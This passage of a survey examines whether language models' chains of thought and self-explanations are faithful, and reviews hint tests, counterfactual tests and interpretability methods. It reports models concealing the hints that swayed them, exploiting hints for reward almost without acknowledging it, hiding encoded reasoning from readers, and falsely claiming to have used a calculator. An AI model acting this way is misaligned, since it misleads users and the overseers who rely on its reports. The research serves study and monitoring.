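- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with a row of dots.
- They had a language model that had not seen the question reword the chain.

One question stated that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the testers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, the model used the altered figure, even though 24% was still in the question, and calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

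The model's reliance on its steps varied widely by task. The steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, where the answer was mostly fixed before the model wrote anything. Replacing the steps with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the steps didn't help merely by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. Rewording the steps hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests that their exact wording didn't carry hidden information useful to the model.

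If cutting the steps changes the answer, the steps affect it, but not necessarily in the way a reader would assume. Suppose the loan model discusses B's debt at length and ends with "so the risk is too high". It might compute its verdict from that last clause alone. Cutting the clause would then change the verdict, even though the discussion of debt had no effect on it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to learn the model's real reasoning, and they treat each test as ruling out one way a chain of thought can be unfaithful.

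### Problems that are too hard without written steps

Some problems may require a language model to use the steps it writes. The model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the model has layers, the argument goes, part of it must be written out, so a reader can see at least that part.

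Lanham and colleagues found some support for this. The model relied on its steps most for algebra problems, where they also helped most, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%. In a separate experiment, models adding 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers relied more on their steps when there were more numbers. Larger models relied on them less for the same sums. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing out steps more often than the model with 175 billion did.

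Other results fit less well. On a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more than it did for any other question set except algebra, so a model can evidently depend on steps it doesn't need. Larger models also need fewer written steps, so a problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be one its successor can solve without doing so.

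Even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, those steps may omit some of what influenced the answer or express it in a form people can't read. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have shown that language models can encode reasoning in text so that a human reader doesn't notice it. A hard problem doesn't guarantee a faithful chain of thought either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined chains that human annotators had judged for faithfulness and found that 69% of the unfaithful ones led to wrong answers. Flagging every chain with a wrong answer identified unfaithful chains better than any of the detection methods tested. Wrong answers are probably more common on hard problems, where the argument that a model needs its steps should be strongest.

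B can take little reassurance from the argument, because weighing three facts about an applicant is easy enough for a language model to do without writing anything down.

### Planting a hint

Another test gives the model a known reason to choose a particular answer and checks whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this test to work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples with a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention it.

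In its current form, the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In the loan example, the tester would add "The branch manager expects a refusal" to A's form. If the model then refused A and cited only her debt, its explanation would omit the deciding factor.

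In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint and questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and a graduate-level science benchmark. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

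Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and also varied with the hint.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
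| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that seems to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention social pressure in their stated reasons and most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules. This is worrying for a loan applicant, since a manager's expectation is a form of social pressure.

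These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run and scored. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's version, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second method of classifying the same chains raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young also ran each question only once with each hint. A model that gives different answers on different runs may switch to the hinted one by chance, and it would then be accurate for its reasoning not to mention the hint.

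The chain of thought may also include an admission that is missing from the final answer. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 cases. In 55.4%, only the chain mentioned the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the chain nor the answer did. Users can read the chain only if the developer displays it.

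### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a chain of thought that omits a hint may only be incomplete. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of values, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out.

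They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test. They then generated many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimated chance with 16 chains reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Mentions of answer-key tags and of marks beside the suggested answer hardly increased.

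The 90% figure shows that the model can say the hint influenced it, but not that it usually does. A model that mentions the hint only one time in ten has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, and an applicant normally sees only one explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava's second argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the two routes from the form to the verdict. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given an input x and a chain c. A subscript h marks an input with the hint, or a chain written after seeing it. Then, averaged over questions,

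direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the chain the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving out the hint but substituting the chain the model wrote with it.

Suppose the loan model gives applicant A a 10% chance of refusal. Adding the manager's opinion to her form while keeping the original chain of thought raises the chance to 30%. Removing the opinion but inserting the chain that the model wrote after reading it raises the chance from 10% to 60%. The opinion's direct effect is therefore 20 percentage points and its indirect effect, through the chain, is 50. The opinion acts mainly through the chain, even if the chain never mentions the manager.

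In the experiments with a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the chains of thought didn't mention the professor. With answer-key tags, which give away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

The results show that a chain that omits a hint can still affect the answer, but it may still be a poor explanation. If the manager's opinion led the model to write three sentences about A's debt, and those sentences led to the refusal, the chain has causal faithfulness, but A would not learn from it that the manager influenced the decision.

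### Asking what would change the answer

A model's stated reason often implies a prediction. If the model really refused B the loan because of his debt, it should approve the same form with low debt. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a direct test in which the model edits a text, such as a film review, as little as possible to reverse its sentiment, and then classifies the edited text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the model needs to classify the edited text in a new conversation. If it can still see its original verdict, that may influence the new one.

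When a model explains its answer by proposing an edit to the text, the edit should change the answer and be small, as with other counterfactual explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) finds that larger models are much better at proposing edits that change their own answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate. The edits stayed close to the original text.

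This result need not conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models rely less on their written steps, or with Young's finding that size hardly predicts whether a model acknowledges a hint, because the three tests measure different abilities. A large model may identify which edit would change its answer, need no written steps to reach that answer, and still not mention the professor's hint.

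*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a broader test, in which a second model predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question. It makes one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, they score 30%, because they add 9 of the 30 percentage points available. The questions came from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and the altered versions were real entries that differed from the originals in at most two features. This method avoids a weakness of hint tests, which stop working once models no longer follow the hints.

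All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the time. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the testers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

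*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident, although the size of the effect depended on how the testers constructed the altered questions.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than those by models from other families. The paper treats this as evidence of privileged access. A simpler possibility is that a model asked to justify a refusal lists the considerations it tends to weigh heavily, whether or not it can observe its own computation, while an outside model lists different ones.

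*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has privileged access to its own behavior. Two small models were trained on the same data about how edits to a prompt affected one of them, and both then predicted the effects of further edits. The model that the data described did no better than the other. Both models had 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no, so the result doesn't rule out privileged access in the much larger models that explained themselves freely. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies similar training.

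Karvonen and colleagues also looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what the code did with them. After an investigating program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that many tests of faithfulness ignore how much a model's answers vary from run to run and with trivial changes such as a missing comma. Running each prompt 30 times deals with the first problem. For the second, Karvonen and colleagues filtered out cases in which any small rewording changed the behaviour.

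### Acting on an explanation that may be unfaithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe the explanations language models give of themselves as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially "actionable", meaning they can help people make decisions. They recommend treating such explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which appears to contradict this.

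Both positions make sense if one separates claims about the case from claims about the model. Suppose the loan model writes that B's debt repayments would leave him too little to live on. A loan officer can check this against B's accounts, and if it is true, it is a reason to refuse him whether or not it influenced the model. Reconstructive explanations of expert systems were useful in the same way. But a statement that B would get the loan if his debt were low is a claim about the model. If it is false, B may spend years paying off his debts and still be refused.

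An explanation used as an argument can still do harm if it is too convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. They suggest that a model should give doctors the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let them decide.

Wrong claims about the model can also hurt well-informed readers the most. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in open-ended text. The explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because the specific predictions in them were often false.

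Developers also use a model's chain of thought to monitor the model for misconduct. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argue that the chain can be informative for this purpose even if it does not exactly match the model's computation. If a chain mentions a plan to cheat, developers have reason to investigate even if it omits other influences, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

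### One decision and the general policy

A language model will also answer global questions, such as "How do you decide who gets a loan?" It might reply that it never approves anyone without a stable income. A single such approval would refute this claim, but testing could not confirm it. The model may also be repeating a rule from the bank's instructions, which it can do without any information about how consistently it follows that rule.

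Explanations of single decisions often contain general rules. GPT-5.2 explained one choice by a principle of not taking active measures, which implied a broader policy, but the model broke that policy when the men and women swapped places. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests such implications only on closely related cases, so a good score on its test is weak evidence about the model's policy as a whole.

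Karvonen and colleagues treat explanations of single behaviours separately from models' reports of their general properties. Jan Betley and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. Even with that awareness, a model that correctly describes itself as a cautious lender could misreport which of B's answers led it to refuse B.

An outside investigator can sometimes establish a general tendency by testing related prompts. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Further prompts showed that the model tended to plot sine waves in MATLAB but not in R or JavaScript, a pattern that the original conversation alone could not have shown.

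### What counts as "the model itself" in an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model requests a tool, such as a database search. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For an agent, "self-explanation" can mean an explanation by the language model or one by the whole system. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) uses "self-explainability" in the wider sense, for complex technical systems that explain their behaviour to a particular audience, with or without reference to the internal workings of an AI model. Most of the approaches in the 105 studies it reviews exist only as concepts.

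The distinction matters if the bank's agent searches a credit register for B by name and retrieves the record of another man with the same name. The language model refuses the loan and explains that B's debt is too heavy. This may be a faithful account of the language model, which was given a record of heavy debt, but as an explanation of the agent's decision it omits that the search retrieved the wrong man's record.

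*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a record of an agent's tool calls should contain: the tool, the format it requires, the values the agent supplied, the result, and the later steps that used the result. The program around the language model can log the calls as it runs them, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did. MYCIN's history tree is similar in this respect. The log comes from outside the language model but from within the agent, so it is part of the agent's explanation of itself.

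*From Features to Actions* (2026) reports that explanations based on such logs can identify what went wrong in a particular run, such as misuse of a tool or failure to recover from an error. But a chronological log doesn't show which later steps used each result. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts logs into graphs that link each tool call to the data it used and produced. One graph can combine several runs to show where they diverged.

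MYCIN's tree also contained the rule behind every question, whereas a tool log doesn't explain why the language model made a call. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model made up a file name for a tool call because it was instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The log would contain the false name but not the instruction that caused it. Logs are also written too late to prevent a harmful action. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, instead read the model's internal state before each action to estimate whether it needs a tool and how risky the call would be.

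For B, the log would show whose record the agent had retrieved. The bank could then run the agent again with the right record to find out whether he lost the loan because of the mistake.

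## Explaining the computation inside language models, from outside and by self-report, 2023 to 2026

When a user asks a language model why it refused a request, its answer may or may not reflect what happened inside the model. Researchers with white-box access can examine the model's internals directly. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what the parts of a trained network represent and how those parts combine to produce an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field's methods and their limits. Researchers also compare models' descriptions of their own computation with the results of these methods, both to check the descriptions and to train models to give accurate ones.

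### Activation patching

A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activations. For example, a researcher runs a model on "Rome is the capital of" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", but replaces one activation with its value from the Rome run. If the answer changes from "France" to "Italy", the model was using that activation to choose the country.

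To compare components, researchers pick a number M that summarises the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. The importance of a component is then

M(normal run) − M(patched run)

In the network version of the loan model, the score is 2a + b + 2h, where unit h switches on for applicants with both a stable income and a long credit history. It is on for A and off for B. Copying A's value of h into B's run raises his score from 2 to 4, and the model approves him. Copying B's value into A's run lowers her score from 5 to 3, but the model still approves her because her low debt gives her another way to qualify. If M is the verdict, h seems to have done nothing for A, but if M is the score, h contributed two points. Language models also often have more than one way to reach an answer, so a patch that changes nothing is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

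B's patched run also puts the network in a state that no real form produces, in which h is on for someone with a short credit history. Black-box explainers have the same problem when they query a model about implausible applicants.

Researchers patch many components, or the connections between them, to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce a behaviour by itself. The ACDC algorithm works back from the output, patches each connection in a separate run, and removes those whose patch changes the result by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient at each connection by the difference in activation between the two forward passes. This treats every effect as linear, so it can miss interactions. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely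 small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

A circuit for one prompt is a local process explanation. A circuit found by averaging over a dataset is closer to a global one, because it describes how the model handles a type of task. Both consist of components such as attention heads, and a reader still has to find out what each component responds to.

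### Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activations that involves many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

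A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a vector of activations v into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and its decoder D rebuilds v from z. Training minimises

‖v − D(z)‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active features small. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, Li and colleagues used autoencoders that turn the 4,096 numbers after each layer into about 131,000 possible features.

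Suppose a two-neuron layer represents a stable income as (1, 0), low debt as (0, 1) and a long credit history as (0.7, 0.7). Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could mean a long credit history at full strength, or a stable income and low debt at a strength of 0.7 each. The values in z add up to 1 on the first reading and 1.4 on the second, so the penalty favours the first. For an applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history, the autoencoder would then wrongly activate the feature for a long one.

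A layer with thousands of neurons has more room to keep features apart, but related errors still occur. A general feature may fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction, and the penalty can make a feature look weaker than it is. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also give different features. The features also leave out any part of the layer's activations that the decoder fails to rebuild.

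New features come without labels, and 131,000 per layer are too many to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models for this kind of labelling, at first for single neurons. One model reads texts that strongly activate the feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model is given only the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

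These labels are only roughly accurate. Li and colleagues tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and found an average correlation of about 0.43. One label described technical terms about computation, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Even an accurate label may mislead, because it describes what activates a feature, not what the feature does. For example, "Applicant is a woman" would be a perfect label for a hidden unit that copies the applicant's sex without affecting the score.

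### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs combine features with circuits. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first build a replacement model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process each word separately. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but swaps the perceptrons for a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce what each perceptron computes, using a small number of active features.

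For one prompt, the method then draws a graph of the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by how strongly its output pushes the target feature. In a graph of A's approval, the edge from h to the score would have a weight of 2, and the edge from low debt to the score would have a weight of 1. Edges from income and credit history would lead into h. An attribution graph is therefore a local process explanation, and unlike a plain circuit, it has parts that people can read.

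The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended where it did. The transcoder is approximate, and *circuit-tracer*, a public program for making the graphs, represents what the transcoder misses as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. Full graphs are too large to read, so people prune them and group their features.

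A replacement that matches a block's output may also compute it through different steps. If one block in the bank's network computed 2a(1 + c), a transcoder could reproduce the result with separate features for 2a and 2ac, and the graph would show a sum that the network never performs. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing a feature and checking whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the release of tools for making these graphs, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The tools work on models with public weights, so outsiders cannot use them on Anthropic's own models.

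### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One approximated the sum, and the other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

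The reply is a good proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and it would be just as good if somebody else had done the sum. In Chandrasekaran's terms, that makes it closer to a knowledge justification than to a trace. The model learned to add by getting answers right and learned to explain addition from people's explanations, so nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. A tester who saw only the answer couldn't have caught the mismatch, because the method the model described and the one it used both give 95. The evidence against the reply depends on the graph being accurate, but carrying the 1 is a distinctive step, and it did not appear in the graph.

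The same study also found mismatches between the model's computation and the reasoning it wrote before its answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on the study, describes a harder problem in which the model was given a proposed solution to check. In its chain of thought, the model defended the solution, which was wrong, while the graph showed the model working backwards from it. Without the proposed solution, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph indicated that it had guessed. On an easier problem, the chain of thought matched the graph. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often written reasoning differs from the computation.

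Researchers have since tried to make such evidence easier to get. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It measures how a small change to an intermediate state affects the model's final states, averages this over many prompts, and uses the result to list the words a state makes the model more likely to produce. It requires no replacement model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. However, the lens lists only single tokens, so "photo" might stand for photography or for the first part of "photoperiodism". It also shows what a state contains but not the steps that led to it. Also in 2026, Florent Draye and colleagues retrained a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few words. This left fewer components between one feature and the next,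 which made the attribution graphs easier to analyse.

### Putting activations into words

Several methods use a language model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Patchscopes (2024) does this without training the model to translate. The researcher writes a prompt with a repeating pattern, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the model's activation at the question mark with the one to be explained. The model then continues the pattern by outputting what it can decode from the activation. Inserting an activation into a foreign context can cause errors, though, because the model was not trained on such inputs.

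LatentQA trains the translator instead. Researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to answer with "triumphant hubris", and save an activation. They then train a second model to answer questions about that activation, such as what tone the reply will have. The translator may answer well simply because it can work out the original instruction from the activation and guess the rest as any reader would. According to Barez and colleagues, Millicent Li and colleagues showed that a translator can pass standard tests of this kind without any access to the target model's internals. White-box access also evidently doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues in which investigators with such tools predicted a model's behaviour no better than investigators who had only transcripts.

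### Training a model with an answer key

Li and colleagues asked whether a model can learn to report facts about its own computation that external tools have already established. For a target model M and a question q, a tool T supplies the answer, and training minimises

−log p(T(M, q) | q)

averaged over the questions, where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the tool's answer. They used three kinds of question. Given a feature of the target, what kinds of input activate it? If someone patches a particular activation, will the answer change, and to what? If someone removes a hint from the prompt, will the answer change, and to what?

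Researchers trained several explainer models on the same answers to test whether a model has privileged access to its own computation. If such access helps, the target model should learn to explain itself better than other models learn to explain it. A language model graded each description of a Llama-3.1-8B feature against the feature's existing label. A second test used ordinary activations, which combine many features, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where the activation pattern occurs.

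| Explainer | Features (0–100) | Ordinary activations (correlation × 100) | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | Identical |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned for chat | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
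| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | – |
| Copying the label of the nearest known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | – |

The 70B model did worse than the target, although it is almost nine times as large. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needs a projection that converts the target's activations into its own format. The model scored 63.9 on features when that projection started from random values, and 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained the projection to line up the two models' activations. That improvement closed more than four fifths of the gap to the target.

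On features, the target's close relatives scored slightly higher than the target itself, but the differences are within the margin of error. On ordinary activations, the target did about as well as the earlier version and beat the chat-tuned version, whose activations are less similar to its own, by nearly three points. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its chat-tuned version explained the target's features much better (57.1) than the target did (43.5), while Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. These results fit the view that an explainer does well when its activations have the same format as the target's and it is good at following instructions. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that similar activations predict good explanations. They still describe the result as privileged access, which is accurate only if closely related models can also have that access.

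The shared format is useful when training data is scarce. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower. A developer with few reliable labels therefore has good reason to train a copy of the target model or a closely related one.

In both activation tests, the researchers give the explainer the activation to describe, so it doesn't need to detect anything about its own state. In the questions about hints, the explainer sees only text. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen3-8B answered the hint questions fully correctly 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. For the questions about patches, the figures were 64.0% and 54.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9% on hints and 5.0% on patches, so almost all of the ability came from the training.

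The gap on hints is large, and a shared format can't explain it. Shared habits might explain it, since a sibling of Qwen3-8B would probably be influenced by many of the same hints. But that comparison included only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it didn't test a sibling. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models on the behaviour of one of them. Their prompts were more varied than multiple-choice questions with a hint, which may explain the difference.

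### Knowing what one would say

In other experiments, researchers ask models about their behaviour instead of their activations. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers using the same record of those answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) adds that this advantage is often confined to simple settings and doesn't consistently carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

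Passing this test doesn't require knowledge of how the answer is produced. If asked what it would decide about B, the loan model could run its formula on his form and report "refuse". It would be right every time without having a description of the formula, and so would an exact copy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the same point about Binder and colleagues' model, which may just be simulating its own response.

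Siyuan Song and colleagues got a negative result when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assign to those sentences. If a model has access to its own knowledge of language, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), any such advantage was largely due to similarity between models. Song and colleagues tested untrained models, but Li and colleagues' table suggests the same alternative explanation for trained ones.

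A related dispute concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a different model can infer the temperature equally well from the same text. The self-report therefore uses only evidence available to any reader, such as how odd the sentence sounds.

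Some results are more favourable to self-report. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained language models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately, much as a loan officer might learn from past decisions that income counts twice as much as debt, and be able to say so. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment had strong controls against guessing from the prompt. But they add, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that the models may be recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the choice as they make it. Such a report is a global explanation, which could be accurate in general but wrong about a particular decision. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies without being specifically trained for it, based on a benchmark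 meant to separate self-knowledge from inference by an outsider. Their performance didn't transfer easily from one task to another.

### Injected concepts and labels from hidden states

In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested introspection in Claude models by changing their internal state directly. While a model processed an unrelated prompt, Lindsey added an activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model reported a change and named the concept. The text contained no clue to the concept, so the report must have depended on the internal state.

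Singh and colleagues question what the models in Lindsey's trials were detecting. The activations in those trials were either normal or altered, so a model that detected only that something was odd would score as well as one that detected a change in its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, by telling it that it was obsessed with the subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result in the original design, but they also often reported an injection in the new trials. When "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and larger or newer models might do better.

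The same paper re-examines experiments in which a model learns, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers computed from its hidden states. Success does not by itself show that a model observes those states, because simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. Similarly, in the loan network, one can work out from the form alone whether unit h is on. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a direction in the hidden states that was unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

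They also set a stricter standard, under which introspection requires a model to represent something about its own states, beyond having states that affect its report. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, and it would detect many injections without monitoring itself in any richer sense. The standard is reasonable for claims about self-awareness, but it may be stricter than an explanation needs, because a crude detector that is reliably right still gives its user true information about the process.

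### Introspective coupling

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations may describe the model as it was when researchers collected the training answers. *Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, reports that this need not happen.

They started from Qwen3-8B and recorded how its answers changed when they removed a cue from the prompt. They used three tasks: multiple-choice questions with a hint, moral judgements of people who describe their conflicts on Reddit, and requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. They then trained the model to predict these changes while discouraging it from changing its answers, by minimising

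error on the explanations + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's current probabilities for its answers have moved from the original ones. Some answers changed even with this restraint, so the researchers could examine cases where the old and new behaviour had different correct explanations. The model's explanations matched its current behaviour in 79% of these cases on the hint questions, 82% on the moral judgements and 63% on the refusals, although every explanation it had trained on described the old behaviour.

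Suppose a language model that decides loan applications would initially refuse applicant B but approve him if he had low debt. Its training data then include the statement "With low debt, the answer would change to approval." By the end of training, the model approves B with his current debt, so low debt would no longer change the answer. A model that had memorised the data would still output that the answer would change, while a coupled model would output that it would not.

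Without the restraint (λ at zero), the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In a separate test on the hint questions, Guo and colleagues kept rewriting the training explanations so that a chosen share of them agreed with the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% agreed, and at 60% or below the explanations were poor overall. Coupling also persisted when all the training explanations described a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers say their account of when coupling occurs is incomplete, because some of their tests with different learning rates contradicted it.

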